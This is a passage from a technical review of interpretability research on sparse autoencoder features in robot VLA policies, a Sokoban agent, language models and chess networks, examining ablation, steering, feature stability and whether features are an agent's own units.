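Short edits do less of this general damage because errors have less time to build up. If an edit had a 1% chance per step of causing an unrecoverable mistake, the robot would avoid one for 10 steps 90% of the time, but for 200 steps only 13% of the time. Jin and colleagues removed features from the action expert for different lengths of time, using starting positions from which the unedited policy had succeeded.

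| Period of removal | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before expected completion | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps before expected completion | 71.1% |
| An earlier 30 steps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Success over whole rollouts was 0% on ten of the 12 tasks and 100% on the other two, although the averages suggest that errors build up steadily. An average success rate can therefore make a feature look moderately important on every task when some tasks don't need it at all.

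Jin and colleagues instructed π0.5, running on a physical robot, to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action expert left the arm farther from the requested chips, while suppressing features at earlier layers gave noisier results. They report no random-feature comparison for these trials. General damage to the policy would also leave the arm farther from the target, so the result doesn't show that the features represent the requested colour.

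### When the label names a movement

Ahmed and colleagues tested labels more directly, by holding a named feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and measuring which way the arm moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 movement labels. For the labels that named a direction of travel, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm from its usual position after 20 steps. Other features and random directions raised the share by no more than 0.08. For the remaining two labels, both for moving down, the share rose only to 0.68 and 0.54.

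This is good evidence that OpenVLA moves the arm through these features. However, labels for the next movement are among the easiest to confirm. In the Sokoban agent, for example, editing the next-action channels almost sets the move directly. Ahmed and colleagues didn't run this test on labels for the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", which matter more for explaining a robot's decisions.

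In π0.5, the same test produced the reversal described earlier for the "+x" feature. To find out why, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, the direction in activation space that most increases +x movement. All nine named features they tested, and four probes trained with labels, pointed slightly away from the gradients for their own movements. Of the 20 features most closely aligned with the +x gradient, 14 were labelled "−x", with precisions of only 0.04 to 0.37. Holding one of these high raised the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 1.00, compared with 0.22 for random features. It also reduced task success from 100% to zero.

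The feature that did produce +x movement would therefore have failed the labelling test, and its label named the opposite direction.

### General and memorised features

A label can also fail because the feature responds to one familiar scene instead of a general situation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's team labelled features by comparing activation traces with rollout video and used a classifier to separate general features from memorised ones. Memorised features are active in only a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann's team classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Swann's team also found that some features can steer the robot.

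Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the method, which averaged all the tokens of a frame into one activation and never tested the labels on episodes a person hadn't inspected. They trained their own SAEs on separate tokens and kept only names that held on new episodes. But their results for OpenVLA don't clearly contradict the earlier finding. Depending on the suite, 15 to 31 of the 16,384 features kept a name for a decision and 13 to 28 kept a name for a state, which is at most 59 features, or about 0.4%, in any one suite. Some of the others may also be general but respond to things that weren't on the list of names. Far more features received names in π0.5, with 4,425 across two streams and three layers for 31 concepts.

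Grant and colleagues argue that if an object was always in the same place during training, like the coin in CoinRun, editing one feature wouldn't show whether that feature represents the object or the place. They tried to separate the two by recording all the activations in part of the action expert during one task and copying them into a rollout of another. In simulation, excluding steps that matched both tasks almost equally well, π0.5's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a physical robot arm, the copied activations made π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of the same size made it carry out that task in 1 of 48 trials.

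Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with activations copied from the recorded run, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the copying, π0.5 went to the new position. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. However, a policy that locates objects afresh each time would also go to the old position in this test, because the copied activations already contain that location. The edit also overwrote the last two layers of the action expert, which comes close to replaying the recorded movements. In a benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite, small displacements of objects reduced π0.5's success to at most 38%, which is stronger evidence of memorised positions.

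Their tests of single features agree better with those of Jin and colleagues. Removing one feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals cut success by half or more. Removals rarely had such a large effect in OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA or SmolVLA's action expert. A feature's effect therefore depends heavily on the policy and on where in the policy the feature is, and its label includes neither.

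### Do failure features cause failures?

Three studies from 2026 looked for features linked to failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* used the features only to predict failure and left interventions to future work. Its new contribution is a test of whether the warning comes before the point of no return, the moment after which OpenVLA's estimated chance of success stays at 10% or below. To find that point, the researchers returned the simulator to earlier moments in a rollout and let OpenVLA try again from there.

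Before that point, a predictor using SAE features separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the raw activations. The intervals overlap, so the SAE's advantage is uncertain. With a strict threshold, the alarm caught 33% of failures in time and gave false alarms in 14% of successful rollouts. A looser threshold caught 88% but gave false alarms in 64%.

The researchers also had a model describe when the features became active. On new clips, the descriptions had an average AUC of 0.76, while shuffled descriptions reached 0.58. One description, about an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored 0.42, far below its shuffled control. These features come from OpenVLA's first layer. When Jin and colleagues ran OpenVLA on a different SAE's reconstruction of that layer, it couldn't complete any task. Features can evidently help predict failure without preserving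 what the policy needs to act.

Ahmed and colleagues edited features to test movement labels, but they did not test whether such edits could prevent or cause failures. On π0.5, their feature-based monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. A monitor using the full activations caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. The named features were less useful for diagnosis. A language model that read a record of them identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule.

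Only Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report fewer failures after acting on such features. They studied robots that carry on as if they had achieved something they hadn't, for example by moving an empty gripper to the destination and opening it. They picked five features most active in these failures and five most active in clean successes, each tied to a region of the image. They then retrained part of the policy to make the first five less active and the others more active.

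| Policy and benchmark | Rollouts with the error, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70.0% → 44.0% | 26.0% → 58.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40.0% → 22.9% | 41.9% → 54.3% |

On a physical robot, the share of rollouts that succeeded without the error rose by an average of 20 percentage points. Across the two simulated benchmarks, average success was 56.2% when Lee and colleagues used features tied to image regions and 42.7% when they chose features from activity averaged over the whole image.

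The improvement shows that failure features can be useful targets for training, but it doesn't show that those features caused the failures. Retraining changes the policy's weights, which can alter many parts of its computation besides the chosen features. Lee and colleagues don't report retraining the policy on random features with similar activity, a comparison that would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing features linked to failure.

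## Is a sparse feature the agent's own unit?

Even if editing a labelled direction changes an agent's behaviour, editing another direction with the same label might have worked just as well. A researcher then has to decide which direction, if either, is the variable the agent computes with. This problem is clear in the Sokoban agent, where SAE features, single channels and probes all fit the same labels.

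### A channel and a feature for the same target

For each square of the board, the agent's last layer outputs 32 numbers, one per channel. Taufeeque and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on these numbers, with 16 to 64 times as many features as channels. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that made sense on inspection, then scored features and channels against the same labels.

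| Label | Channel | F1 | SAE feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 17 | 97.8 | 278 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved target or box | 7, positive values | 92.8 | 212 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 7, negative values | 93.0 | 179 | 91.6 |

For "target", the difference of 0.2 points gives no reason to prefer either candidate. Both mark a square next to the target instead of the target, so the researchers shifted the label by one square before scoring. Without the shift, both would have looked useless, although a convolutional layer can easily read a value from a neighbouring square.

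The SAE's features for the agent's next move (up, down, left or right) scored on average 5.9 points below the matching channels, with gaps from about 1 point for "down" to 9 for "left". The "left" feature is more precise than its channel (96.1% against 85.5%), but its recall is much lower (63.2% against 84.6%). The top-k rule may be partly responsible. The SAE in these examples has k = 8, so it keeps only the eight largest entries on each square, and a feature that responds to an upcoming left move is set to zero if eight others respond more strongly. In that case, the gap would come from the SAE rather than the agent.

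A linear probe that could combine all the channels scored 85.0 for "left" and 92.2 for "right", compared with 85.1 and 91.7 for the single channels. The other channels therefore add almost nothing to a linear prediction of these two moves, which suggests that one channel holds most of the relevant information. These label scores don't show that the agent reads the information from that channel.

### One variable or two?

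Channel 7 is positive where a target or box is unsolved and negative where a box is on a target. The SAE has a separate feature for each case. It could hardly do otherwise, because the entries of its code can't be negative. To represent a signed number c, it needs two features with opposite directions:

c = max(0, c) − max(0, −c)

The SAE would have two features even if the agent had only one variable, running from "solved" to "unsolved". But the single channel could also hold two variables, if later layers used only the positive values to plan pushes and only the negative values to keep track of which targets are taken. The two variables could share a channel because a target can't be solved and unsolved at once. The labels are true on the same squares in both cases, so the F1 scores would be the same.

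An intervention could distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the channel is −1 on a solved square and 1 on an unsolved one. In a hypothetical agent, the researcher measures how strongly the agent plans to push the box on that square and how strongly it treats the target as taken.

| Channel set to | One variable: push, taken | Two variables: push, taken |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
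| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The two agents behave identically at −1 and 1, the values that occur in play, and differ only at 0. A real agent might fall between the two, and a 0 on a square with a box could conflict with other channels. The researcher should therefore try several intermediate values.

Deciding whether feature 278 or channel 17 is the agent's own unit for "target" requires a different edit. Feature 278's direction may combine channel 17 with small amounts of other channels. A researcher could change channel 17 alone, then make a change of the same size along the rest of the feature's direction. If only the first edit makes the agent push boxes to a different square, the channel is the better candidate. If both edits do, the agent probably spreads the target's position over several channels.

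### How features split, merge and absorb each other

The number of features in an SAE also affects which units it finds. In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters.

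Splitting a feature can sharply lower its label score even when the SAE loses no information. Suppose a small SAE for a maze-playing agent has a perfect "ghost nearby" feature, and a larger SAE trained on the same agent splits it into four features, one for each side of the player. If ghosts come equally often from every side, each new feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 for "ghost nearby", so its F1 score is 0.4. One of the four would score 1 for the label "ghost on the left".

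A larger SAE can also merge features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both are present at strength 1, the penalty for two separate features is 2λ. A merged "blue square" feature reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This reduction is the same whether or not later layers treat blue squares differently from other blue things.

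In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the standard example from language models. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature can also encode the first letter, so the general feature stays off for "lion" even though the word starts with L.

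In an agent, a "ghost in the corner" feature might absorb part of "ghost nearby" in the same way. If one ghost in ten is in a corner, the "ghost nearby" feature would have a recall of 0.9 and, with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.95. A monitor that relied on that feature would miss every ghost in a corner. Ablating the feature would also leave the agent's response to those ghosts unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent has a backup ghost detector.

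A human label can also cover more than one of the network's features. Chanin suggests that "letter L" might correspond to two features in a language model, one for capital L and one for lowercase. If so, scoring single features against this label would penalise an SAE that had correctly found both.

### No canonical set of features

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared sizes by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. In the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the 768-feature SAE. One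 of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3.

One way to test whether features can be divided is to train a second SAE on the directions of the first. One such "meta-SAE" described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler ones, with about four active for each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

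This is good evidence that larger SAEs often build features out of recognisable parts, but weaker evidence about the network's own units. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. The network might also use "Einstein" as a single variable whose direction is close to "scientist" because later layers process the two similarly. Testing this would require changing the parts separately.

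### Different random seeds, different features

An SAE's features also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of features were shared. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

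Shared features had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, described as "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", scored 0.91 on detection. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and a description about punctuation. A high label score therefore doesn't show that retraining the SAE would produce the same feature again.

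Feature instability varies a lot. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Their matching rule was easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's because it used only the decoder. Their SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in top-k SAEs, which studies of agents often use, than in SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

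Most of the features in Gerasimov's SAEs reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also rarer (active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more often. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time from their descriptions alone, so a label's content can indicate stability even when its score doesn't. But a researcher who kept only stable features might lose the ones for rare, important situations.

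Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different seeds tend to lie in the same region of activation space. Suppose an agent represents a ghost's position relative to the player as a point in a plane. One SAE could use three evenly spaced features, with one pointing left, while another could use the same three rotated by 60 degrees, with one pointing right. If ghosts come equally often from all angles, both sets reconstruct the position perfectly and have the same average penalty. The closest features in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, too low to count as a match, yet both sets describe the same plane. The label "ghost on the left" would fit the first SAE's left-pointing feature better than any feature in the second.

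This probably explains some of the instability. However, the unstable features share a large region, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so even unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably.

### Useful without being unique

Researchers don't need a unique decomposition for every purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space. A physicist can describe the same motion in different coordinate systems and still predict it correctly. Similarly, any set of features that works on new rollouts is good enough for prediction.

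Some interventions also can't show which SAE's features are the agent's own. If an agent moves directly away from a ghost, pushing the agent's activations in any direction in the ghost plane should change its movement to match. Features from both SAEs would then pass a causal test, and neither set would be more "the agent's own", because the agent's unit would be the whole plane. A preferred direction appears only if the agent treats some directions differently, for instance by moving right whenever the ghost's horizontal position passes a threshold but ignoring its vertical position.

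This defence doesn't justify conclusions about what an agent lacks. If a researcher trains one SAE on a CoinRun agent and finds no coin feature, another seed or a larger SAE might still produce one. The defence also doesn't justify counting features to measure how many concepts an agent has, because splitting and merging change the count without changing the agent.

### Concepts without human names

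Some of an agent's concepts may have no human name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero. (Schut and colleagues released a first version as a preprint in 2023.) They used no SAE. AlphaZero's search ranks some continuations above others, so for each concept the researchers looked for a sparse direction v that satisfies

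v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ is the network's activation along the line AlphaZero chose and z⁻ its activation along a worse line. The direction therefore represents something that the chosen line has more of, whether or not anyone can describe it. (For things that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality runs the other way.)

This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others, and it learned faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Second, they kept only directions that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters'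 games, which removed another 27.1%.

The researchers then taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

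| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight gains and two losses the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. The improvement is still more than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published error were right.

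It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations, as random positions did in the experiment with the early version of AlphaZero.

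The concepts are hard to put into words. In one example, White seems to have a strong attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. The researchers describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A search for features that match "king safety" or "mobility" would probably miss it. But none of these tests changes AlphaZero's activations along v to see whether it plays differently. The concepts are candidate units without human names, and it is as uncertain whether AlphaZero computes with them as whether it computes with a labelled feature that nobody has edited.

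In another study of a strong chess-playing network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. We would expect this drop if the deeper layers used concepts that people don't have. It could also occur if they encoded the familiar concepts in a less accessible form or dropped information they no longer needed.

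Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, adapted SAEs to look for planning concepts in Leela Chess Zero. The SAE receives the current position together with a later one, taken from either a good or a bad line of play. Its code has two parts, c for what the two lines share and d for what distinguishes them. Training adds the penalty

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

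where + and − mark the good and bad lines, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term makes the shared features equal in both lines. The second discourages any distinguishing feature from being active in both.

The separation worked only slightly. A linear probe that used the distinguishing features to recognise good lines had a precision of 0.575, compared with 0.541 for the shared features. If good and bad lines are equally common, guessing would give 0.5. Poupart presents two features in detail, which seem to concern protecting pieces and threats from rooks, and says they are cherry-picked. The method can in principle find plans that nobody has named, but choosing examples that a person can recognise again favours familiar concepts. Poupart also groups features automatically by when they are active, which doesn't require names. The study reports no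 interventions on the features.

### Four criteria for a unit

Under the working definition, a feature is a unit only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour as the feature's description predicts. This causal test rules out features that only accompany an action, but several candidates can still pass, as with the ghost plane. Researchers can then use stability, simplicity and the network's weights to choose between them, though none of these can replace the causal test.

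A feature that recurs across SAE seeds isn't an accident of one SAE training run, but the agent may still not use it, since every SAE with the same penalty might merge "blue" and "square" in the same way. Retraining the agent tests whether learning the task reliably produces the same kind of unit. Even if it doesn't, each agent could still use its own units, because two agents can solve a task differently.

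Two measures of simplicity can favour different sets of features. Three colours and three shapes can be described with six features, or with nine that each stand for one combination. The six make a shorter list, but the nine need only one active feature per object instead of two. SAE training rewards having fewer active features, while a person who wants a short explanation may prefer the shorter list. Simplicity of either kind is evidence of what the agent does only if the simpler account also predicts the results of edits better.

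Tracing a candidate's role in the weights is harder, but it can distinguish between candidates that label scores can't. If the next layer's weights use channel 17 but little of the rest of feature 278's direction, the channel is the better description of what the agent uses. The feature is the better description if the weights use the whole combination.

The Sokoban path channels do well on most of these criteria. Editing the box-movement channels usually changes the agent's moves in the way the channels' labels predict, though the evidence for the agent-movement channels is weaker. The channels come from the agent itself, so SAE seeds can't affect them, and four retrained agents developed similar ones. Their kernels show how a plan grows, turns and stops at walls. The channels do worst on simplicity, because the plan is spread over 59 of them and some are nearly identical.

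These results may not extend to channels 7 and 17, which represent targets and boxes rather than paths. Both channels have higher F1 scores than many features that researchers have called interpretable, but it is still unknown whether the agent reads "solved" and "unsolved" as one variable or two. Testing this would require setting channel 7 to values between the two.
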